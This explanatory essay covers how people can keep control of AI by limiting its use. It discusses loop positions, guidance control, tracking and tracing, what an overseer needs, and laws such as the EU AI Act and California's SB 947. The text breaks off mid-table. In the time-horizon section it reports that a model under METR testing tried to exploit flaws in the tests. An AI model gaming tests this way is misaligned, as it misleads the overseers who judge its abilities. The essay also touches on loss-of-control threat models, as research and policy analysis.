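# Whether humans can keep control of AI by limiting its adoption, and what meaningful human control requires

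## What it means to control AI, and to adopt it

Human control of artificial intelligence is the power of people to direct, limit or stop what an AI system does, before or while it acts. Engineers, lawyers and political theorists have written about it, and it now concerns ordinary managers too, because firms and governments have begun giving AI systems work that used to need a person at every step. Most writers on the subject want humans to stay in control, but they disagree about how. Some would use AI in fewer places, some would build systems that accept correction, and some would rely on law and trained supervisors. Others doubt that any of this will be enough, because people may willingly give up control little by little for the sake of convenience.

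People, firms and states adopt AI when they start using it and hand over tasks and decisions to it. More adoption doesn't always mean less control. A firm can use many AI systems and control them closely, or use one and lose track of what it does. Someone who has the authority to switch a system off, but lacks the knowledge, time or means to do so, has only nominal control. Human control is meaningful when the people responsible can shape what happens.

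### Four stages at which people can limit use

An AI system can pass through four stages, and people can set limits at each. Development is the training and testing of a system before anyone uses it for real work. Internal use is use by the company that built the system, whether or not the company ever releases it. In deployment, the developer or an organisation that runs the system makes it available for real use. Adoption comes last and can deepen for years.

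Suppose a company builds a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and repairs software over many steps with little human input. During development, the company trains it on programming problems and tests it on isolated computers. Then its own engineers start giving the agent their work, perhaps including the code for training its successor. Later the company sells access, and a bank installs the agent for its programmers. They give it small repairs, then whole features, and after a couple of years nobody at the bank has read most of the code that moves customers' money.

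Now suppose the company decides that the agent is too risky to sell. The bank never gets it, but the company's engineers keep using it, perhaps heavily. According to OpenAI figures reported by the technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. The systems inside a company may also be better than the ones it sells. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's remark that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones.

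Suppose instead that the bank forbids its programmers to use coding agents. The developer can still train, use and sell them, and another bank can still buy one. If a government freezes the training of more capable models, the agents already on the market remain available, and the bank can keep giving them more of its work. A rule that only barred the developer from using its agents internally would leave it free to sell them to everyone else.

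Limiting an early stage, such as training, also prevents the later stages for systems that don't exist yet, because nobody can deploy a model that was never trained. It does little about systems already in use. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lose most of their control over them once they release them. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, observe that developers of open-weight chatbots generally have no oversight of what others do with them, and that users can remove the built-in controls through further training.

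### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood wrote their paper because lawmakers and standards bodies, in the EU and elsewhere, rely on "human oversight" without defining it or distinguishing it from control. They found an older definition of control in the management literature, as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". In the same literature, oversight means watching over what others do without doing it directly.

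Manheim and Homewood build on this to distinguish control of AI from oversight. Control happens before or during a system's operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight mostly happens afterwards, or at the level of policy, and is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or give someone a reason to prevent the next one. The bank's engineers exercise control when they cut the coding agent off from the live customer database, and oversight when they read through its changes every Friday, find a bad one and reverse it.

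Oversight after the fact can be adequate when someone can undo the error. Banks catch some fraud as it happens and reverse other fraudulent payments later, often leaving customers no worse off. After-the-fact oversight is a poor substitute for control when the harm is permanent or nobody notices it for months. Some oversight happens in advance. The usual example is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults before release. But finding a fault prevents harm only if somebody acts on it, so Manheim and Homewood conclude that preventive oversight always depends on control.

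The distinction between oversight and control can depend on how one defines the system. An inspector at the end of an automated production line oversees the system if it is defined as the line alone, but is part of the system's controls if the definition includes the inspector. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, as long as the firm states what the inspector is there to prevent and how.

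They are more worried about code. They argue that people can't meaningfully oversee a language model in real time as it changes a complex piece of software, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will do. Teams can run tests, and can sometimes prove mathematically that a program behaves as specified. Their argument surely applies more to a sprawling old banking system than to a ten-line fix. Still, it suggests that the bank should worry more about what the agent can access than about who is watching it.

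### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human in the loop must approve before the system can act. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can intervene. When a human is out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the system's action in time.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. It illustrates the difference with two adjacent levels from an older scale of automation. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. So if the human is distracted or away, the system does nothing at level five but acts at level six.

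One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for routes, and out of the loop at the moment of emergency braking. But the driver may have set the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand, which Baum and Laux count as a way of being on the loop in advance. They think setting limits ahead of time may still work for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for a human to monitor.

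Coding agents fit the same pattern. A programmer who must approve every command is in the loop, and one who watches while the agent runs is on the loop. One who starts the agent at night and goes home is out of the loop for each command, but back in it the next morning if nothing goes live without their approval. By mid-October 2026, according to ixbt.com, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running sixteen or more. These figures don't measure how closely the researchers checked the results, but it is hard to see how anyone could approve each step of sixteen agents.

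Having a human in the loop does not by itself guarantee control. A process may need a person's signature to proceed even if that person never reads the page, and Manheim and Homewood warn that such arrangements can lend "a veneer of human oversight" to a process that is effectively automatic.

### How "meaningful human control" spread beyond weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of worry about that veneer. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a briefing for diplomats, the British non-profit Article 36 pointed out that someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on, knowing nothing else, is in the loop but doesn't exercise meaningful control. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the group with coining the phrase, which campaigners and some states then took up in talks on autonomous weapons. Article 36 (2016) later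 defended the vague word "meaningful" as marking a threshold that states still had to define, and argued that "appropriate" or "effective" would have needed defining too. EU law makes similar demands without using the phrase. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Baum and Laux report that many read it as requiring a human in the loop. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which Baum and Laux interpret as requiring someone on the loop who has a real capacity to intervene. Researchers on AI in general have borrowed the phrase itself. Manheim and Homewood cite a 2021 proposal by Methnani and colleagues to secure "meaningful human control" by varying how much a system may do alone.

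### How much AI is in use

About a fifth of American firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share at 19.8% in early May 2026, counting any firm that had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives the Bureau's figure for the end of July as 22%, up four percentage points since the start of the year. Older figures aren't comparable because, until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services (Federal Reserve, 2026).

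The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a supermarket chain as one firm each, so the share of firms using AI understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, puts adoption at 18% of firms around the turn of the year but 32% when weighted by employment. But according to Tran, about half of the AI-using firms in a February Census survey appeared not to use it for any specified task, so if adoption means handing over decisions, the true share must be well below 22%.

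Large companies have gone further. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. At the larger organisations, 31% of respondents reported scaling coding agents. Employees were describing their own employers, and "scaling" can mean different things, so the rise is probably more informative than the level.

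Some businesses have adopted AI without setting formal rules for its use. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports on a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's training programme for small businesses, who are not a typical group. About 74% of the owners who used AI had no formal policy on how employees may use it.

The length of the tasks that agents can complete bears more directly on control, because more can happen between human checks during a longer task. The standard measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the human time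 at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. Relying on reporting by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

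METR stresses that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks at a success rate of one half, so a horizon of a week does not mean that an agent can work unsupervised for a week. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and the human baseline is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. METR also warned in May that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The November update adds longer tasks, though its full title still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Cheating is one reason for the difficulty, and when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. Results also vary by type of work. A January note from METR (2026) put horizons 40 to 100 times lower for tasks done by looking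 at a computer screen than for software. Models still do badly where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI's time horizons are far shorter in real work inside AI companies than on benchmarks. OpenAI's figures, as reported by ixbt.com, give this some support. Its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's staff choose what to delegate and may delegate harder tasks as the models improve. These figures may still be more useful than benchmarks for questions of control, because they describe work that people actually delegated.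 The completion rate for the shorter tasks has doubled from 23% in March.

### Where the views part

There are four competing views on whether and how people can keep control of AI. The first is that they can do so by limiting where they use it, since they keep any decision they don't hand over. The second is that AI systems should be built so that even very capable agents stay within their limits and accept correction or shutdown. The third is that laws, institutions and trained overseers should ensure that someone is able to step in and is answerable for the result. The fourth and most pessimistic view is that people gradually lose control even if every system works as intended and every act of adoption is voluntary, because people and institutions come to depend on AI and lose their influence as it replaces them.

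They disagree on four questions of fact. If one firm or country limits its use of AI and its rivals don't, does the limit last? If a developer holds back a release but can keep using the model itself, does anyone outside the company gain control? Do human reviewers catch the errors they are meant to catch, or do they mostly approve what they review? Can an organisation take work back from AI once its own people's skills have lapsed?

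## What makes human control real rather than nominal

All four views depend on distinguishing a person who controls a system from one who merely signs off on it. Limiting AI to a few tasks won't help much if the people in charge of those tasks approve whatever appears on the screen, and a law requiring oversight achieves little if a signature satisfies it. Article 36's example of someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on shows that a person's presence isn't enough, but it doesn't show what else the person needs.

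### Guidance control

Many later writers build on an answer that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew from the philosophy of free will in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a worry about weapons. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, perhaps nobody knew enough, or had enough influence, to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. On their view, the control worth having is the kind that makes a person responsible for what happens, and philosophers had already studied that kind of control for decades.

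Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action when the process that led to it meets two requirements. First, the process must respond to reasons, so that in a fair range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have led the person to do so. Someone with agoraphobia fails this requirement if they see a stranger hurt in the street and know they should help, but can't leave the house. Second, the process must be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the decision, because they chose to rely on the coin and know that others will hold them responsible for the result. A victim of brainwashing doesn't own their decisions, even if their behaviour responds well to reasons.

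Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists: they think people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary physical causes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose a compatibilist theory because one that rests responsibility on some special power of the human will might imply that responsibility disappears whenever a machine makes a decision. A compatibilist can treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, so that a commander acts through a drone much as the coin-tosser acts through the coin. Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements then become conditions, called tracking and tracing, on the whole system of people and machines.

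### Tracking and tracing

To meet the tracking condition, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain with a tennis match. You are watching the Wimbledon final and leave the room. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final, which the same player won. You come back, see him win and turn off the television. Later he wins this year's match too. Your belief that he is the champion is true and you had good grounds for it, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost.

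A weapon that tracks whether children are near its target must therefore be able to register them if they were there and not register them if they weren't, even in situations that haven't happened. It must also track what the people responsible would want it to do. If they would call off the attack because of the children, the weapon has to call it off.

A system can do well in testing without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that correctly told wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Engineers can fix this kind of problem by improving the system or by simplifying its surroundings. For example, a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may meet the tracking condition on a road where cyclists have a separate lane.

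The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving, where a driver too drunk to steer is still responsible for the crash because the responsibility traces back to a sober decision to drink. With complex machines, it may trace back to someone other than the operator. A pilot should check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they may have to do, but they rely on mechanics, inspectors and engineers to check this. If the pilot checked properly and the design was at fault, the designers are responsible. They also have a duty to make such checks possible.

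A system can meet the tracking condition but fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Everyone means well, but nobody both understands the weapon and takes responsibility for it, so tracing fails. If on one mission the weapon doesn't fire near civilians, just as its commanders would wish, it meets the tracking condition, but the good result doesn't depend on anyone who did both. The drunk driver is roughly the reverse case, since the crash traces back to a clear decision but the driver no longer responds to reasons.

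The same gap can appear in hiring. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a fictional personnel executive, Herbert, who rejects a candidate named April because an accredited AI system recommended rejecting her. The system is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to believe it isn't. Although he formally has the final say, Kozlovski, following earlier work by Baum and colleagues, argues that he isn't directly responsible for the discrimination. He doesn't know he is discriminating, he can't explain why the system ranked April as it did, and the rejection expresses no prejudice of his.

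A system can meet both conditions and still be used to commit a crime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what she wants and she is clearly responsible for the crime. They also don't require anyone to approve each strike, because a commander who understands the weapon can set its limits in advance. But they doubt that commanders will understand a weapon just because a procedure says they must. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before launching such a weapon. The list includes its range and explosive power, whether it can follow the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take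 it over.

### Four properties for designers

An engineer can't do much with an instruction to make a system responsive to moral reasons. Thirteen researchers in Delft, van den Hoven among them, tried to close the distance. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have:

- It has an explicitly defined range of morally significant situations in which it ought to operate, and the AI stays within that range.
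- The people and the AI have appropriate representations that are compatible with each other.
- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The first property extends an idea from the car industry. Carmakers specify the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system can function, and outside those conditions the human driver is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want designers to also specify where a system ought to operate, much as people ought to use a hammer for nails even though it can serve as a weapon.

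The properties came from brainstorming across disciplines, so they are proposals and not findings, but they are still useful for spotting bad designs. One of the paper's two examples is a car that can complete whole trips by itself and whose maker advertises that ability. The driver must stay alert and take over when an alarm sounds, but the car doesn't monitor whether the driver is alert. Such a car seems to lack the third property, because it leaves the driver responsible for something its design makes difficult. The other example is a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. It doesn't explain the scores, which puts an employer who uses it in Herbert's position.

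### What an overseer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement, and a designer who stopped working on the system years ago might satisfy the tracing condition. Someone running a hospital or a bank has the narrower question of whether the person assigned to watch the system can oversee it effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that overseers are effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

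Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. It may take the form of a stop button for a factory robot, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a broken stop button or the right to object in an organisation that ignores objections by default.

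Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. The overseer doesn't have to understand everything about the system. Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out. An overseer may lack it if they are badly short of sleep, or if the job is too dull for anyone to stay focused. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. An overseer can lack these intentions without any malice. For example, a manager who has to keep hiring fair and also pick only the strongest-looking candidates may find that the two duties conflict.

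Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, and that an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has fitting intentions. Intentions matter because a person can have meaningful control of a weapon and still use it unlawfully. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the commander who launches an unlawful attack has meaningful control over her weapon, but anyone who wants to prevent war crimes should not make her its overseer.

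The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the four conditions to the quality of the overseer's job, drawing on co-design workshops and job design theory. Interesting work and some autonomy help people stay attentive, and a satisfying job may make good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues don't try to specify how much of each condition is enough, which depends on the setting.

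### Control as setting and reaching goals

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control without reference to responsibility, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be foregone conclusions, so wanting the sun to rise doesn't put anyone in control of the sunrise. Winning the lottery without cheating doesn't count as control either, because nobody can do it reliably. The goals may be set by a person, a company or a whole society, which achieves them through a "system" that can include machines, other people and institutions.

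Control in this sense has four parts. The first is the ability to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. A traveller stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road or book a later flight, but one who refuses to change plans may miss the whole holiday. The second is a working control loop, in which the system senses its situation, decides what to do, acts, and then senses again. Any step can fail. For example, a bus company that senses demand only through its app may miss elderly passengers who don't use it and cut a route they depend on.

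The third part, requisite variety, is an idea from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. A system must have enough different responses, of enough strength and at the right speed, to deal with whatever happens in its environment. Chin and colleagues give the example of a heating system meant to keep a room near 20°C. It copes on an ordinary winter day, but in a blizzard the room gets cold even with the heater at full power, although the thermostat reads the temperature correctly and makes the right decision. More heating power wouldn't help if the thermostat took one reading a year. It also wouldn't help if somebody had configured the heater never to run at full power, because only the capacity that the system will actually use counts.

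The last part is goal alignment, which means that the aims of the system's parts must serve the aims of the whole. A delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter whether they also want to learn the guitar. Alignment can conflict with variety. Strict rules keep drivers in line with the company's aims, but they take away responses that a driver might need when a road is closed.

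Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, a possibility that most of the literature on losing control of AI overlooks. For example, a court flooded with AI-generated fake evidence may no longer be able to reach sound verdicts, even though no AI has taken over the court. An AI can also gain control without people losing it, just as a delivery company controls its deliveries without deciding how each driver unloads the van.

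Applied to human control, the definition's weakness is that it doesn't require anyone to be answerable. A bank that reliably got what it wanted from software none of its staff understood might well count as in control, but it would fail the tracing condition. The definition is more useful for exposing a lack of capacity, which talk of responsibility can easily hide. A conscientious, well-informed reviewer with ten times too many cases would not be in control by this definition.

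### Whose reasons, and how much control

Tracking requires a system to respond to human reasons, but people often have bad ones. Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, and not the motivating reasons that people act on. Kozlovski agrees that this looks right for a car whose owner wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed in revenge. But he doubts that the car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund, even though the decision is terrible.

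The commander of the unlawful attack has meaningful control of her weapon if control depends on motivating reasons, but not if it depends on normative reasons, because the weapon ignores the strongest reasons against the attack. But a machine that followed only good reasons would have to assess its users' reasons, and people who could do only what their machines allowed would hardly be in control of them. The most workable arrangement is probably for systems to follow their users' wishes within limits that lawmakers and designers set openly, which is close to what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose.

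Even inside such limits, reasons sometimes don't settle what to do. Kozlovski takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person chooses between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal in value and toss a coin. Kozlovski argues that such cases will arise both for systems that track only normative reasons and for systems that stay inside a moral operating range. Another proposal in the literature is to rank reasons and always follow the higher-ranking one, so that a car puts safety above its driver's immediate wishes, but he finds that this doesn't solve the problem either.

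He describes two ways of choosing in these cases and endorses neither. One is to pick a more precise meaning of "better", more or less arbitrarily, and apply it. The other comes from Ruth Chang, who thinks a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and thereby give themselves a reason to prefer it. Ranking software has usually used the first method, without any notice to users. It always produces an order, and when the reasons don't settle which option is better, the order depends on weights a designer chose. If Chang is right, designers should have the software flag these cases so that a person can decide them.

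Chin and colleagues report Sven Nyholm's argument that most writers too quickly assume control over AI is good. Controlling yourself is usually good, he argues, but controlling another person is slavery, so some kinds of control over an AI may be bad. Vacek replied that limited but considerable control is still desirable. Nyholm's comparison applies only if an AI system is enough like a person for control to wrong it, and few people would say that of software that ranks job applicants. A more practical reason not to want maximum control is Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", cited by Chin and colleagues, in which tightening control in one place tends to loosen it elsewhere. For example, if a firm dictates every step to its researchers, they may obey but fail to make the discoveries it hired them to make.

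### A checklist

Regulators and courts have their own tests of when a person's involvement counts, but the accounts above already cover most of what a manager would need to check. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) gives the clearest statement of the time requirement. It takes from Boardman and Butcher the definition of meaningful control as the human capacity to make informed choices in adequate time to influence an AI system.

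| Condition | Question to ask | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | May this person change or refuse the result? | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, who want responsibility to match authority |
| Information | Does the person know enough about the case and the system to notice an error? | Sterz and colleagues (epistemic access); Chin and colleagues (sensing) |
| Competence | Could the person judge the case, and does he or she know where the system is weak? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing); Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (ability) |
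| Time | Can the person look and act before the result takes effect? | Liu and Xu; Sterz and colleagues; Chin and colleagues (requisite variety) |
| Effective means | Does stepping in change what happens? | Sterz and colleagues (causal power); Chin and colleagues (intervention) |
| Accountability | Does somebody who understands the system know that they must answer for it? | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (tracing); Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues |
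| Affordable refusal | Is there an alternative that lets the person say no at a bearable cost? | Indirect: Sterz and colleagues; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |

Competence is on the list even though Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their definition. They think it makes the other conditions more likely, and a manager can check it more easily than "epistemic access". Self-control and fitting intentions don't have separate rows. An organisation can't make people have good intentions, but it can avoid giving them exhausting jobs or conflicting duties.

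The requirement that overseers be able to override an AI without being penalized has the weakest support. Sterz and colleagues might object to it, since they count an unattractive option as a real one. But they also suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may stop overriding when they can't think of a good explanation. And in the theory behind tracking and tracing, a coercive threat is a reason to deny that someone controlled their action. The prospect of a bad performance review is much milder pressure than a threat, but it also reduces control, and overseers face it every day.

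### A doctor and a triage list

Suppose an emergency department uses AI to rank its waiting patients by urgency, and nobody is seen until the doctor in charge approves the list. Tonight the AI ranks an old man nineteenth of 24 patients. He says he is tired and has no fever. The doctor notices on his chart that he takes steroids, which can hide the signs of a serious infection. She moves him to third place, and a colleague examines him within minutes. In this case, the doctor has real control. The variations that follow each change one condition, but the hospital's log shows her approval in all of them.

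The doctor's control would be nominal if hospital policy let only the consultant change the order of the list. Her approval would just confirm that she had seen it, and if she rang the consultant and got no answer, she would approve it. Her control would also be nominal if she had the authority to change the order but the screen showed only names, ages and ranks, not medication. Even with the same medical skill, she would notice nothing unusual about number nineteen.

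If the person approving the list lacks competence, they see the word "steroids" on the screen but don't recognize its significance. They might be an administrator, or a young doctor who has never ranked patients without the software.

Too little time undermines human control even when everything else is in place. Suppose the software produces a new list every two minutes. With 24 patients, the doctor has five seconds for each chart, even if she does nothing else. On a quiet night with four patients, she would have half a minute for each and might manage. Her control depends on how busy the department is, and it fails on the busy nights, when a mistake is most likely.

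Without effective means, she can move the old man to third place, but the next update will put him back at nineteenth because his readings haven't changed. Liu and Xu discuss a similar case, in which a physician disputes an AI diagnosis. They say the system must let her correct it and the correction must take effect, since otherwise her button is a pseudo-option.

A lack of accountability weakens control more slowly. Suppose the staff approve lists through a shared login, the software company assumes that doctors will catch what the model misses, and the hospital assumes that the company has tested for cases like this one. The doctor can still move the old man tonight. But when a patient deteriorates in the waiting room, nobody finds out who approved the list or why the software ranked him so low, and nobody who understands the software feels responsible for its mistakes. Over months, the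 approvals may well become a formality.

Finally, suppose it is hard to say no. Every change to the list now needs a written justification and counts against the department's waiting-time target. The nurses no longer rank patients by hand, so rejecting the whole list would stop the queue. The doctor still has the authority, the knowledge, the time and a button that works. She would fill in the form if she were sure something was wrong with the old man, but she thinks the chance is perhaps one in ten, and with a dozen such hunches a night she will let most of them go. The hospital could fix this fairly cheaply by letting her move a patient without a form and by keeping a nurse on each shift who can still do triage without the software.

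## The case for keeping control by limiting where AI is used

The simplest argument for keeping control by limiting where people use AI is that nobody has to take back a decision they never handed over. If an emergency department never installs triage software and its nurses go on ranking the patients, it doesn't need a doctor with time to catch the software's mistakes. The nurses will make mistakes too, but the hospital knows roughly what those look like and whom to ask about them.

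A limit can also work when nobody understands the system it applies to. A bank may not know why its coding agent made a particular change, but it can check whether the agent has a password to the customer database. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo found that researchers don't agree on which abilities would let an AI system escape human control, or on how much of any ability would be dangerous. They argue that policymakers can't wait for those answers but can already decide where a system is used and what it can access.

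Few people who argue for limiting where AI is used want to do without it. Some would ban particular uses, and others would reserve certain decisions for people. The more ambitious proposals would ban whole kinds of system, while the most practical ones would restrict what a system can do in a given place.

### Banned uses and reserved decisions

The EU has banned some uses of AI since February 2025. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, and the police may not use it to predict that someone will commit a crime from profiling alone. These bans apply however the software works, so a company that uses AI to read its employees' moods from their faces breaks the law no matter how good the software is.

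But a ban on uses covers only the harms that lawmakers anticipated, and it doesn't apply where they granted exceptions. Employers may still use AI to infer emotions for medical or safety reasons, and the police may use it to support a human assessment based on facts about a crime. The Act also exempts military systems and most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Article 5 therefore limits deployment and adoption but does little to limit development.

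From 2027, California will require people to take part in decisions to discipline or fire workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", in September 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, employers may not discipline or fire anyone by relying *solely* on an automated system. If they rely on one *primarily*, a person must corroborate the result. The law is less strict than CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* suggests when it describes a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone. For example, if software flags an employee as chronically absent but her manager finds in her file that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's output against her.

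An earlier bill with the same name would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and contractors as well as employees, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). Newsom vetoed it in 2025, saying it burdened businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", as Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*. SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it doesn't stop an employer from letting software reject job applicants with no person involved.

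Even for dismissals, the law may not require an employer to corroborate the software's result if the employer says it was one factor among several. The manager may also corroborate the result using the same information the software used, so if the timecards are wrong, the manager and the software can make the same mistake.

Two other new California laws have a similar structure. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other prohibits lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI, in the words of Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. Laws that use words like "solely", "replace" and "fully" stop an institution from handing AI the last step of a decision, but still let it hand over nearly everything before that.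 The person who takes the last step has real control only if they have the time, knowledge and authority to disagree.

### Bans on kinds of system

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, organised a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes the preamble, which describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The signatories want the ban to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security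 adviser Susan Rice.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, wrote that this is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right that the prohibition is conditional, but it is a ban for now because nobody can yet meet its conditions.

Like other limits on development, such a ban would leave existing systems alone and also allow new ones below the threshold. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, considers this a strength. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that governments can prohibit superintelligence while other AI development continues, and that merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. He reports that the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the UK in September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative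 Greg Casar have announced one in the United States.

The threshold is hard to apply in advance because a developer can't test, before training a model, whether it will outperform all humans. An enforceable ban would need a measure that inspectors can check beforehand, such as the computing power to be used in training. That would be a rough proxy, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computing power.

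Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw the line at autonomy instead of intelligence. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and they sort systems into five levels by how much the model decides. In an accounts department, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises an invoice for a clerk |
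| Router | Which of several paths the program takes | It sends odd invoices to a manager and the rest to a clerk |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | It fills in the payee and amount on a payment form |
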